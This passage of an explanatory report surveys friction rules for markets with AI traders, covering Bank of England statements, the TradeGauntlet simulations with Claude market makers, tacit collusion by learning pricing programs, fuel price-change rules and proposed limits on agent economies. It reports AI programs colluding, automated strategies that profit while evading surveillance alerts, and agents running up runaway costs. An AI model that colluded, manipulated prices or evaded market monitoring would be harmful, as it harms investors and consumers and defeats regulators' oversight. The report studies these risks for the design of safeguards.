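A manipulator could instead push the price down with real sales. Suppose a trader sells 20,000 shares as the price falls from $100 to $95, at an average of $97.50. If buyers return during the pause and the auction sets a price of $99, the trader loses $30,000 buying the shares back. The scheme makes money only if the auction price is below $97.50, perhaps because the pause alarms other investors, or if the trader has another position that gains more than the shares lose. That position could be a derivative that pays out when the share price falls.

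The closest evidence of traders profiting in this way comes from price limits, not pauses. In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (2019), Chen, Gao and colleagues used records of individual accounts on the Shenzhen exchange, where most shares could not rise more than 10% in a day. Large investors tended to buy on the day a share reached the upper limit and sell the next day. The more they bought, the more the price later fell. When the exchange tightened the limit to 5% for troubled companies, trading in their shares changed in ways that support the researchers' view that the limits caused this behaviour.

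The daily limit helps investors who buy early because it leaves some other buyers unable to trade until the next day, when they can buy from the early buyers at a higher price. A five-minute pause leaves much less unmet demand, since the reopening auction can set a new price almost at once. The Shenzhen result is therefore a stronger argument against daily limits than against short pauses.

### What the Bank of England says about AI traders

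In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could make a crisis more volatile if they all responded to the same event in the same way (Breeden, 2026). She said research could explore whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

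A kill switch usually stops a particular program or firm, so someone has to work out which one is at fault. A circuit breaker stops everyone, so it doesn't require that step, and it could also stop a cascade in which no program is faulty. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee sees risks even when each system pursues its intended objective.

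The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a forum of industry and academic experts called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. In February, its members thought that agents might act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some also feared that switching off one system could block payments across the financial system. These were members' own views, not Bank policy.

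The concern about speed applies mainly to a switch that a person has to operate. An exchange's computer can check every trade against a price band before allowing it, however fast the agents are. The magnet effect is harder to avoid, because programs that plan ahead could learn to sell before a halt as people do, and perhaps sooner.

Breeden's speech did not propose a rule. The Bank is still studying how such agents behave, with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Their joint study, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), began in June and puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. It compares the models' decisions with those of programs that follow fixed rules, and looks for conditions that make the models herd, meaning they make the same trades at the same time. The BIS outline of the study also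 includes testing ways to influence the models' behaviour.

The results may be more useful for deciding whether a circuit breaker is needed than for setting its threshold. A portfolio manager decides what to own, but a magnet effect depends on how traders send orders in the minutes before a halt, so the simulation would have to model those orders to show whether a halt made selling worse. Breeden also wants the research to explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which would change the agents instead of the market's rules.

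Officials have become more concerned over the past year, mostly about what agents could do. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), an April letter to the same committee, gave a similar assessment but said the risks could increase quickly. The Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

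By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A circuit breaker could at best limit the volatility. Collusion can keep prices wrong without the sudden movement that triggers a halt, and Hautsch and Horvath's results suggest that a pause may make liquidity worse.

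The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It treats this mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk. Business Quarter adds that the committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

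In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms generally, so these agents may not be used for trading. In June, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

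Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further than Breeden in September and called for an AI kill switch before regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). None of these statements introduces a new halt for AI traders or sets a threshold for one.

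## Order limits and market designs tested on AI traders

Most of the evidence so far concerns people and hand-written programs. A few experiments have tested rules on traders that learn or that run on language models. These experiments use simulated markets, where researchers can run the same session with and without a rule.

### Three checks on orders

*TradeGauntlet*, published in November 2026, measures both what such rules prevent and their drawbacks. It simulates an order book for one security. Each side of the book has 10 lots (a lot is a standard quantity) at each of three prices, and the simulator refills them every second. One trader is being tested, and the others follow preset rules. The simulator draws the security's value and the background orders before trading starts, so they are the same in every version of a session.

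The researchers tested three order checks, which are automatic tests that can reject an order before it reaches the market:

- The per-order check rejects an order for more than twice the usual quantity at the best price, so normally more than 20 lots. It also rejects an order that would put the trader at a third price on the same side of the book, or that would trade against one of the trader's own orders.
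- The cap on total resting quantity applies the 20-lot limit to all the trader's waiting orders on one side combined. Without it, a trader could split a large order into small ones that each pass the per-order check.
- The cancellation throttle rejects every new order once the trader has placed at least 20 orders in the last 30 minutes and cancelled more than 90% of them. The trader can still cancel.

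### Language models as market makers

The researchers ran 1,680 sessions with two of Anthropic's language models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejections, and then sent new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. In half the sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

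A surveillance program looked for three patterns that resemble spoofing or layering, and for self-matches, in which a trader buys from itself. A model can do this by accident if it raises its bid to 1,003 while its old offer at 1,002 is still in the book. Regulators watch for self-matches because they can make a security look more actively traded than it is.

Every alert in the 1,680 sessions was a self-match during market making. The table compares sessions without checks to sessions with the per-order check and the cap. Two-sided fills, the smaller of the amounts the model bought and sold, measure how much market making it did.

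| Model | Reminder | Checks | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | No | No | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | No | Yes | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | Yes | No | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | Yes | Yes | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet | No | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | No | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | Yes | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | Yes | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

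The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit of two prices on each side, 16 were attempted self-matches, and only nine came from the cap. The price limit was aimed at layering, but it mostly blocked ordinary offers, because honest market makers often quote at several prices, which adds depth.

The reminder worked less consistently than the checks. It lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points without a detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder reduced its fills by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. A reminder works only through the model's response to it, and these two models from the same company responded differently.

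### Why there were no alerts

The surveillance program raised no alerts partly because the per-order check rejects any order that would trade against one of the trader's own orders, which makes self-matches impossible. Sonnet still attempted 16 self-matches. The check blocked them, as a friction rule should, but the model had not become more careful.

The same problem affects one of the spoofing alerts. It requires a group of suspicious orders totalling at least three times the usual depth, but the cap limits the total to twice the usual depth, so the alert cannot go off whatever the trader intends.

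An automated search also found strategies that profited from the price movements their own orders caused without triggering any of the surveillance rules. The researchers then trained a detector on similar strategies. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions that used the strategies from the search, but also 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker that traded in large quantities. An alarm based on the order-to-trade ratio did worse on both counts, flagging 76% of the search's sessions and 22 of the honest market maker's 100. The trained detector's 100% detection rate is probably too optimistic, because it was trained on the same family of strategies.

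### How much a cap prevents

To measure prevention directly, the researchers compared a trader's wealth in a market where prices respond to the order book with its wealth in one where they do not. The result depends heavily on how prices respond. In the simplest version, they depend on the imbalance of the book:

imbalance = (lots to buy − lots to sell) / (lots to buy + lots to sell)

The book normally holds 30 lots on each side. A false order to buy 20 lots, the most the cap allows, creates an imbalance of 20/80, or 0.25, while an uncapped order for 60 lots creates an imbalance of 0.5. The cap removes a scripted spoofer's entire gain if prices move only when the imbalance exceeds 0.4, but none of it if they move at 0.2. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, so neither result shows how well a cap would work on a real exchange.

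They also estimated the response from one day of trading in five Nasdaq shares in 2012, and let price movements grow in proportion to the imbalance. The 20-lot cap then reduced the largest gains they found by about 40%, and a 10-lot cap by 60% or more. These figures are rough because the researchers picked the best results after seeing the scores. When only orders close to the best price affected other traders, the 20-lot cap reduced the gain by 0–25%.

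Results from a second simulator also cast doubt on size caps. The simulator contains more than a thousand traders, and prices move only because those traders react. Displaying six times the usual depth moved the price no more after one second than displaying the usual depth. If real markets behave this way, a spoofer could show a smaller order and have nearly the same effect, so a cap on size would do little to prevent spoofing.

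### What honest traders lose

The researchers also ran scripts that imitate honest traders. The 20-lot cap hardly affected small market makers or investors buying in small pieces. The 10-lot cap prevented more manipulation in the simulator, but it shut out two larger market makers almost completely. An investor following a fixed buying schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order.

The throttle hurt the market maker that traded in large quantities more than the 20-lot cap did. In one-hour sessions with all the checks, the market maker's volume fell by 75%, from about 301 lots to 74, and the throttle rejected an average of 169 orders.

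A market maker that replaces one bid and one offer every minute places 20 orders in ten minutes. If it has cancelled more than 90% of them by then, the throttle stops it from quoting. Rejected orders do not count, so it cannot lower its cancellation rate by submitting more orders and has to wait for old ones to drop out of the 30-minute window.

The throttle can stop a firm that makes one trade for every 11 orders. This is much harsher than the fees on real exchanges, which typically began at 50 to 100 orders per trade and let firms continue if they paid. The serious harm the throttle did is therefore evidence against this setting, but only weak evidence against limits on cancellation in general.

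The simulator cannot show how a whole market would adapt, because its background traders do not widen their spreads when a rule exposes them to losses, and traders cannot move to another exchange. It also does not model speed differences between firms, so it provides no evidence about latency arbitrage. The sessions with language models cannot show how often AI traders would manipulate a real market, since the sessions covered only two models with honest tasks, and 7% to 8% of them contained an unreadable reply.

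### Hiding the best prices

A cap limits the size of a false order. An exchange can also change which orders other traders see. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes hiding a fixed number of price levels on each side of the order book, starting with the best price. Traders can still trade at the hidden prices.

If the best bids are $99, $98 and $97 and the exchange hides the highest level, other traders see only the bids at $98 and below. A spoofer who wants a false bid to be seen has to place it further from the market, where it is less persuasive.

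The simulated market had 64 ordinary traders and one exploiter. Some ordinary traders ignored the order book, while others used it to estimate which prices would be accepted. The exploiter bought at low prices and could then spoof, posting false bids for 200 units to push the price up before selling. Wang and colleagues let the ordinary traders choose among 13 strategies and the exploiter choose whether to spoof, then looked for outcomes in which no trader gained by changing its choice.

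Hiding levels made spoofing less common in most settings and eliminated it in some, but it also deprived honest traders of information. When the security's value changed slowly or moderately, hiding one or two levels left ordinary traders better off overall than a fully visible book did. When the value changed quickly, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because the orders were out of date by the time traders saw them.

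Welfare varied by only about 3% in the main results, with the traders' combined gains ranging from about 41,000 to 42,400. The study did not measure spreads, depth or latency arbitrage. On a real exchange, hiding the best prices would make it harder for investors to know what they will pay.

A spoofer can try to discover the hidden prices by sending small orders. It usually needed several attempts each time to do this profitably, and some of the orders traded by accident. Wang and colleagues concluded that the effort and risk outweighed the extra profit. A message fee would also make these attempts more expensive. But their spoofer followed scripts, and a program that learned by trial and error might find a better response to a partly hidden book.

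### Smaller price steps

Tick size, the smallest permitted step between prices, can affect collusion. American share prices once moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz found in 1994 that market makers avoided the odd eighths, which effectively doubled the step to 25 cents. Many people took this as a sign of tacit collusion, and the finding helped bring about decimal prices. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, asked whether tick size also matters for market makers that learn.

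A simplified example shows how a one-cent tick can remove the incentive to undercut a rival. Two market makers sell a share worth $100, and each buyer takes the cheaper offer or chooses at random between equal ones. If both ask $100.02, each earns an average of one cent per buyer. A market maker that cut its price to $100.01 would win every buyer but still earn only one cent from each, so neither gains by cutting.

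At $100.03, each market maker earns 1.5 cents per buyer, but one that cut its price by one cent would earn two cents, so that price does not last. The highest stable markup is therefore two ticks, which is two cents with a one-cent tick and ten cents with a five-cent tick.

Cartea, Chang and Penalva proved that, for pairs of identical market makers, several kinds of learning program settle on a stable price. The programs saw only the results of their own offers, not their rivals' prices. The price they settled on was often more profitable than the lowest stable price. The range of stable prices shrinks towards the competitive price as the tick gets smaller.

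An exchange can limit what AI trading programs gain from collusion without having to detect it. A smaller tick, the minimum price increment, made prices more likely to exceed the competitive level, but they exceeded it by less and trading became cheaper. The programs also took longer to settle, which could offset some of the benefit.

The limit does not hold for ordinary Q-learning, the method used in many of the collusion experiments described earlier. Q-learning programs often ended up with prices above even the highest stable price. One of the two programs typically earned less and failed to switch to a better price. This looks more like a learning error than a cartel, and a smaller tick does not guarantee that the programs will correct it.

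### Rules for particular behaviour

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, argue for rules that target particular behaviour rather than uniform limits on volatility or turnover. Their October study trained three kinds of trading program on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The program they call rational sought steady returns, the manipulative one received a bonus for trading often, and the herd-following one received a bonus for following recent trends.

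The rational programs had the most volatile returns. The manipulative ones had the fewest periods of loss, but theirs lasted longest. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that a rule against volatility could penalise useful traders and miss harmful ones.

The experiment gives this conclusion little support. The programs traded separately and could not move prices, so the program labeled "manipulative" could not manipulate the market. The experiment measured the programs' own losses, not harm to the market. The results also came from one training run per setting and from looking at charts.

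A follow-up paper makes a stronger case. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models each price movement as:

price movement = β × direction of the last movement + news

The direction is +1 or −1. If most traders follow trends, β is positive. If most trade against them, β is negative. Let s be the typical size of the news. A run of falling prices then lasts on average:

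average length = 1 / Φ(−β/s)

The run lasts 6.3 periods when β equals s and 1.2 periods when β equals −s. Volatility and turnover are the same in both markets, so no limit on either measure could distinguish between them.

A regulator could tell them apart by counting how often prices move in the same direction twice in a row. If β is a tenth the size of s, about 2,700 observations are enough for 95% confidence. The count would show what traders are doing as a group, but not which of them are responsible.

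Aldridge also finds that a uniform fee can stop profit-seeking programs from trading with a trend but never makes it profitable for them to trade against one. Market makers will trade against a trend if the spread pays them enough. In one example, price falls lasted an average of 2.6 periods with herd-followers alone, 3.6 when profit-seeking programs joined them, and 2.0 with herd-followers and market makers. But market makers leave all at once when too much money follows the trend, and they return only after much of that money has gone.

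The paper's preferred solution is maker-taker pricing, in which an exchange pays traders whose waiting orders are filled and charges those who trade against them. Aldridge calls this "behavior-specific", but it depends only on the type of order, so the exchange does not have to classify the trader or know its motive. The October study also recommends fees on high cancellation ratios and trading halts in single securities, which likewise apply to everyone.

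The argument is a good reason to choose carefully which actions a friction rule charges for or restricts. For example, maker-taker pricing might improve liquidity during a sell-off, but like other charges on trades, it would do little to prevent spoofing.

Rules that treat kinds of trader differently are harder to apply. Some categories can be checked against records, such as whether an account belongs to a private individual, but telling a stabilising program from a manipulative one takes judgement. The trained detector in *TradeGauntlet* wrongly flagged 15% of one honest market maker's sessions.

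A program's classification may also become inaccurate. The October study's rational programs seemed to stabilise the market when they traded alone. In Aldridge's model, a profit-seeking program in a market with herd-followers never trades against them, and if enough similar programs are following the trend, it learns to do the same. A regulator who had tested the program alone and classed it as stabilising would then exempt a trader that prolongs price falls.

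## Limits on how often sellers may change prices

Some governments limit how often petrol stations may change their prices, a friction rule aimed at coordinated pricing. Like the trading programs that learned to collude in simulations, petrol stations can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. When stations can change prices every hour, rivals can punish a cut quickly. A limit on changes should let a station that cuts its price keep the extra customers for longer.

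### What a price cut earns

Suppose two neighbouring stations together sell 500 litres an hour, and drivers always choose the cheaper one. Both earn a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each makes €25 an hour. If one station cuts its price by a cent, it sells all 500 litres at a margin of nine cents and makes €45 an hour, €20 more than before, until its rival responds. The rival then starts a price war that lowers both margins to five cents, so each station makes €12.50 an hour, half of what it made originally.

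| How often prices can change | Gain before the rival responds | Net result with a one-day price war | Net result with a two-day price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | €20 | −€280 | −€580 |
| Daily | €480 | €180 | −€120 |

The daily limit makes the cut profitable if the price war lasts one day, but not if it lasts two. In general, the cut pays if:

20 × hours before the rival responds > 12.50 × hours of price war

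A price war therefore deters the cut if it lasts more than 1.6 times as long as the rival took to respond. That means two hours if sellers can change prices hourly and two days if they can change them daily. Two days is not long for an oil company, so a daily limit makes collusion harder to sustain but does not rule it out.

A rule that limits only price increases does not slow a rival's punishment of a price cut. The rival can still match the cut within the hour, and the station that made the cut cannot raise its price again until the next permitted time.

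### Austria's noon rule

Austria chose this second kind of rule in 2011. Stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon, but could lower them at any time.

*Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, 2021) uses the synthetic control method to estimate what Austrian prices would have been without the Act, by combining data from places that had no such rule. Immediately after the Act took effect, petrol was 23.4% cheaper than this estimate and diesel 6.6% cheaper. The long-term effects were substantially smaller.

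The first figure is suspiciously large. In Perth, Australia, a station's whole margin over the wholesale price was less than a tenth of the pump price, so stronger competition between stations could hardly have cut prices by almost a quarter on its own.

Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, also found that Austria's rule lowered petrol prices at first. Using data from 2005 to 2018, they concluded that later measures to publicise prices reversed the benefit and left prices higher. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, cite other studies that found higher profit margins for oil companies, and a recent one that found no significant effect on prices.

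### Germany copies the rule

Germany adopted the noon rule on 1 April 2026, after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices. Until then, the average station changed its petrol price up to 22 times a day, according to the German government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The president of Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, had publicly expressed reservations about copying Austria.

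In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it at about 15,000 stations. They measured the margin as the price before taxes and fees minus the wholesale price. Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on what else they adjusted for. Diesel margins rose by two to three cents, but they had varied so much before the rule that the increase was not statistically significant.

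There is good evidence that petrol margins rose, but weaker evidence that the rule caused the increase. The rule applied to every German station at once, so Jung and colleagues had no comparison group. The study period also included Easter and a wartime oil shock. Pump prices often respond slowly to wholesale prices, and the researchers allowed for this only by averaging wholesale prices over three days. A fall in wholesale prices in early April could therefore have raised margins for a while under any rule. The researchers also had no sales figures, so their average does not reflect drivers who switched to cheaper hours.

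The pattern within the day is easier to attribute to the rule. Prices used to peak seven or eight times a day. Now they peak once, just after noon, and are lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon. heise's *ADAC* reports the motoring club ADAC's finding that the noon increase averaged about nine cents for E10 petrol and 10.5 cents for diesel in the first two and a half weeks. dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that a later ADAC analysis found a record gap of 14.6 cents between the day's highest and lowest E10 prices. Prices now change less often, but bad timing costs more for drivers who have to fill up in the early afternoon.

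ADAC describes the noon increase as a risk surcharge. A station that sets its price too low at noon cannot raise it for 24 hours, while one that sets it too high can lower it at any time. Stations would add such a surcharge even without colluding, much as a market maker widens the spread when it cannot cancel a quote.

Petrol margins rose about 0.8 cents less at the largest chains than at small and independent stations. Jung and colleagues suggest that the large chains held back because they expected more scrutiny from regulators. Yet just over two thirds of the independents surveyed by their trade association wanted to abolish the rule, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (August 2026).

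Compliance was also poor at first. An analysis of official price data found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the rule, despite possible fines of up to €100,000, according to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). The government's first evaluation found that prices were steadier during the day but that fuel was probably not cheaper, Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports. By 23 September, abolishing the rule was on the agenda of the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

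### Two rules in the laboratory

Western Australia has a stricter rule. Stations must keep the same price for 24 hours and cannot even lower it. *Regulation of retail gasoline prices* (Angerer, 2020) compared this rule with Austria's in a laboratory. Groups of five people sold an unnamed product for 15 two-minute "days". They could see each other's prices but could not otherwise communicate. Six groups sold under each rule, and six more sold under no rule.

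| Rule | Sellers' average profit compared with no rule |
|---|---|
| Price increases only at the start of the day | 79% higher |
| One price for the whole day | 54% lower |
| Markup of at most 25% | No significant difference |

Under the Austrian rule, sellers started each day with high prices because they could always lower them later. By the end of the day, their markups had fallen to about the same level as in the markets without a rule, a little below 7%. But markups over the whole day averaged about 10%, compared with 6.5% without a rule. The pattern was similar in Germany, where prices were high at noon and then fell slowly.

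When sellers had to keep one price all day, a seller who asked too much lost customers until the next day, which made sellers compete harder.

The differences are large, but they are less certain than Angerer's statistics imply. The profit comparisons treat 900 daily results as independent, although they come from only 12 markets, in which sellers reacted to each other. The result for the 24-hour rule also conflicts with an earlier experiment, Haucap and Müller's *The Effects of Gasoline Price Regulations*, which according to Angerer found that the rule made no difference. Sellers in Angerer's experiment also had only 15 short days to learn to coordinate, which took years in the real market with this rule.

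### How Perth's stations learned to coordinate

Western Australia introduced its rule in January 2001. By 2 p.m. each day, every station sends the government its price for the next day, which it must charge for 24 hours from 6 a.m. The government publishes these prices online from 2:30 p.m.

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied 1.6 million daily prices from petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, between 2001 and 2015. Prices moved in cycles, with a jump of about 11 cents a litre followed by small daily cuts. For the first eight years, the jumps came on different days of the week and the cuts varied in size. From April 2009, most jumps came on Thursdays, and from March 2010, stations typically cut their prices by exactly two cents a day until the next jump.

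BP, which had the most stations, led the change. In 2009 it raised prices on Wednesdays and its rivals followed a day later. When the rivals moved to Fridays that August, BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, even though this left its prices 10–15% above theirs for two days a week. A price war with Caltex, another large chain, followed. For one week in early 2010, BP raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday and at none on Wednesday. The next week, its three main rivals raised theirs on Thursday.

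After that, BP went back to Wednesdays, but with only some of its stations (12 to 16 in January 2011). In at least 90% of weeks, each rival's median price on Thursday exactly matched these stations' median price on Wednesday.

This gave BP considerable control over prices for the whole week. With six daily cuts of two cents, the week's average margin is six cents below the margin on the day of the jump. Between March 2010 and July 2012, BP raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 to 17 cents. If its rivals matched the price and wholesale costs stayed the same, this would have raised the average margin from about 8.2 to 11 cents.

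BP also seems to have tested whether its rivals still needed its Wednesday increase as a signal. In some weeks it skipped that increase and raised its prices on Thursday instead. The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths did not raise theirs that Thursday the first time, but they did the next two times. BP stopped leading on Wednesdays altogether in August 2012, and the Thursday increases continued. Prices on the day of the jump varied more between stations after that, but stations corrected the differences themselves. A station that was two cents too high on Thursday usually cut its price by four cents on Friday instead of two.

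The average margin rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising in other Australian cities, so Byrne and de Roos used difference-in-differences to estimate Perth's extra increase. They estimated 3.49 cents using data from 2009 onwards and 1.00 cent, a 19% increase, using data from 2003 onwards.

### Why a predictable rival is easier to follow

The 24-hour rule probably helped BP communicate with its rivals through its prices. BP's Wednesday price appeared online on Tuesday afternoon, and its rivals had until 2 p.m. on Wednesday to choose their prices for Thursday. They also knew BP could not reverse an increase in the meantime. Without the rule, a station can raise its price for an hour, see that nobody follows and lower it again, so its rivals can infer less from an increase about what it will do next.

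The rule also made a failed price increase expensive, because BP had to keep its high price for a full day. BP reduced this cost by raising prices first at only a few stations and, from 2011, by changing which stations went first. The government's website made this possible by letting rivals see a price increase anywhere in the city.

Byrne and de Roos show that companies can coordinate under a 24-hour rule, but they do not show that the rule causes coordination. Perth had the rule for eight years before the Thursday pattern appeared, and the researchers could not observe Perth without it. They also could not rule out secret communication between the companies.

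Petrol retailers in Melbourne learned to coordinate prices without a 24-hour rule. They used a platform that shared their prices, and took about five years to settle on a stable arrangement, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes retailers on such a platform using price changes as offers and counteroffers over how to share the profits. Fast access to rivals' prices may therefore matter more for coordination than how often stations can change their own.

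Hiding prices from rivals would usually hide them from drivers too, and drivers who can compare prices put pressure on stations to lower them. Bernhardt and colleagues estimate that Germany's public price database, which began in 2013, reduced fuel prices by two to three cents a litre.

### Limits on pricing algorithms

Many sellers now leave pricing to software, which can respond to a rival within minutes. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This suggests that the software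 weakened competition, since a station that simply became better at judging demand should have gained even without a rival nearby.

Germany's noon rule does not limit price cuts, so software can still match a competitor's cut immediately. Jung and colleagues compared stations by brand size and region but not by whether they used pricing software, so their results do not show whether the rule had a different effect on stations that used it.

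Software can also raise prices without collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that online retailers with fast price updates responded quickly to price changes by slower rivals. A slow seller that expects this has little reason to cut its price. In the example of the two petrol stations, suppose one can change its price only once a day and the other matches any cut after an hour. If the slow station cuts its price by a cent, it gains €20 in the first hour, then loses €2.50 an hour for the other 23 because both stations now charge less. It ends the day €37.50 worse off.

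If both stations had to set their prices at the same time once a day, the cut would earn €480 on the first day. This is the reasoning behind proposals to limit how often algorithms can change prices. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that competition law cannot solve the problem because the sellers have not agreed on anything. They propose regulating the algorithms directly, by limiting how often the algorithms can change prices or restricting their use of rivals' prices.

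The most serious objection to the first proposal comes from Perth, where petrol stations set prices simultaneously once a day. This removes the advantage of speed, yet the stations still learned to coordinate. A limit on price changes might therefore prevent the harm that Brown and MacKay describe but fail against patient sellers who signal through their prices. Restricting the use of rivals' prices would address signalling more directly, but a regulator would have to inspect the software or its data to enforce it, whereas enforcing a limit on price changes requires only a record of prices.

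A limit can also raise prices. If costs are volatile, a seller that cannot change its price until tomorrow may charge more today to protect itself. A shop with food about to expire would have to wait to mark it down unless the rule exempted price cuts. That exemption would let rivals match cuts immediately. If the rule covered only algorithms, a regulator would have to establish whether a person or a program had set each price.

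## Friction rules for AI agents outside exchanges

A government can limit petrol price changes because it can check every station's prices. AI agents also negotiate by message, book appointments, buy computing time and hire other agents, and often no single authority can see all of this. Researchers have still proposed friction rules for such agents, mostly by analogy with financial markets. Only one of the main proposals includes experiments, which measured wasted computing rather than harmful strategies.

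### Slowing a whole economy of agents

Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote two of the broadest proposals. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect personal AI assistants to haggle with each other far faster than people can follow, which they call high-frequency negotiation. They suggest keeping agents in linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human economy. Agents would bid for scarce resources, and automated overseers could put suspicious transactions on hold. They argue for this design but don't test it, and they recommend small pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

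The second proposal, also untested, is closer to the rules of an exchange. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose circuit breakers that respond in stages to warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for the fastest agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. They argue that regulating visible interactions may be easier than making sure an opaque system pursues the goals people intend.

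Some of the other proposed rules depend on judging the agent's conduct. For example, an agent would pay a deposit before taking on an important task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. A friction rule would instead take the deposit after an event that anyone can check, such as a missed delivery.

Who could impose friction rules depends on where the agents operate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes agents within one organisation, agents on a platform with shared rules, and agents on the open internet. A platform could require delays before transactions, set quotas for shared resources and pause activity. On the open internet, an organisation can limit only its own agents, for example by capping how often they act and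 how much they spend. The framework cites experiments showing that agents can exhaust shared resources or collude, but it does not test whether its delays and quotas would help.

Reid and colleagues worry that shopping agents will all switch to the cheapest insurer or energy supplier, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. They expect a mandatory delay to dampen such swings, but it would help only if the supplier could see the waiting orders and change its price for them. Suppose 10,000 agents want a supplier's low price and it can afford to serve only 1,000 of them at that price. Without a delay, the supplier can raise its price after the first 1,000 orders. If orders take a day to reach it, all 10,000 agents may commit before it can respond.

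The position paper *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that aligning each agent may not be enough if the market rewards speed or manipulation, because agents can learn what it rewards. It proposes that designers write the rules for matching orders in a mathematical form, so that they can prove what the rules guarantee. A designer could prove, for instance, that no trader can cancel an order early, but whether this makes spoofing unprofitable depends on how other traders respond. The paper includes no experiment.

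### Limits on calls, time and spending

In late 2025, two AI agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill over 11 days. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses this case to argue for hard limits on an agent's running time, spending and calls to language models and other services. After each step, a separate program adds up what the agent has used and stops the agent if it has reached a limit. If the agent creates helpers, their budgets must come out of its own, so it cannot escape its limits by delegating.

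In the main experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. Agents with a limit on tokens, the units of text that language models process, used 90% fewer tokens than agents without one. They solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without the limit. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The agents with the limit also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and received updates on their remaining budget, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction came from the token limit itself.

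In another experiment, on 50 research topics, the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total allowed, but one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the program stopped it. The program can count the tokens a call has used only when the call ends, so one large call can exceed the limit. If a limit must never be exceeded, the owner has to set it lower or restrict the size of each call.

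None of the four experiments included an agent that was trying to cause harm. They provide good evidence that limits can stop runaway costs, but a harmful agent could still cause harm within its budget.

### Permissions that depend on a test

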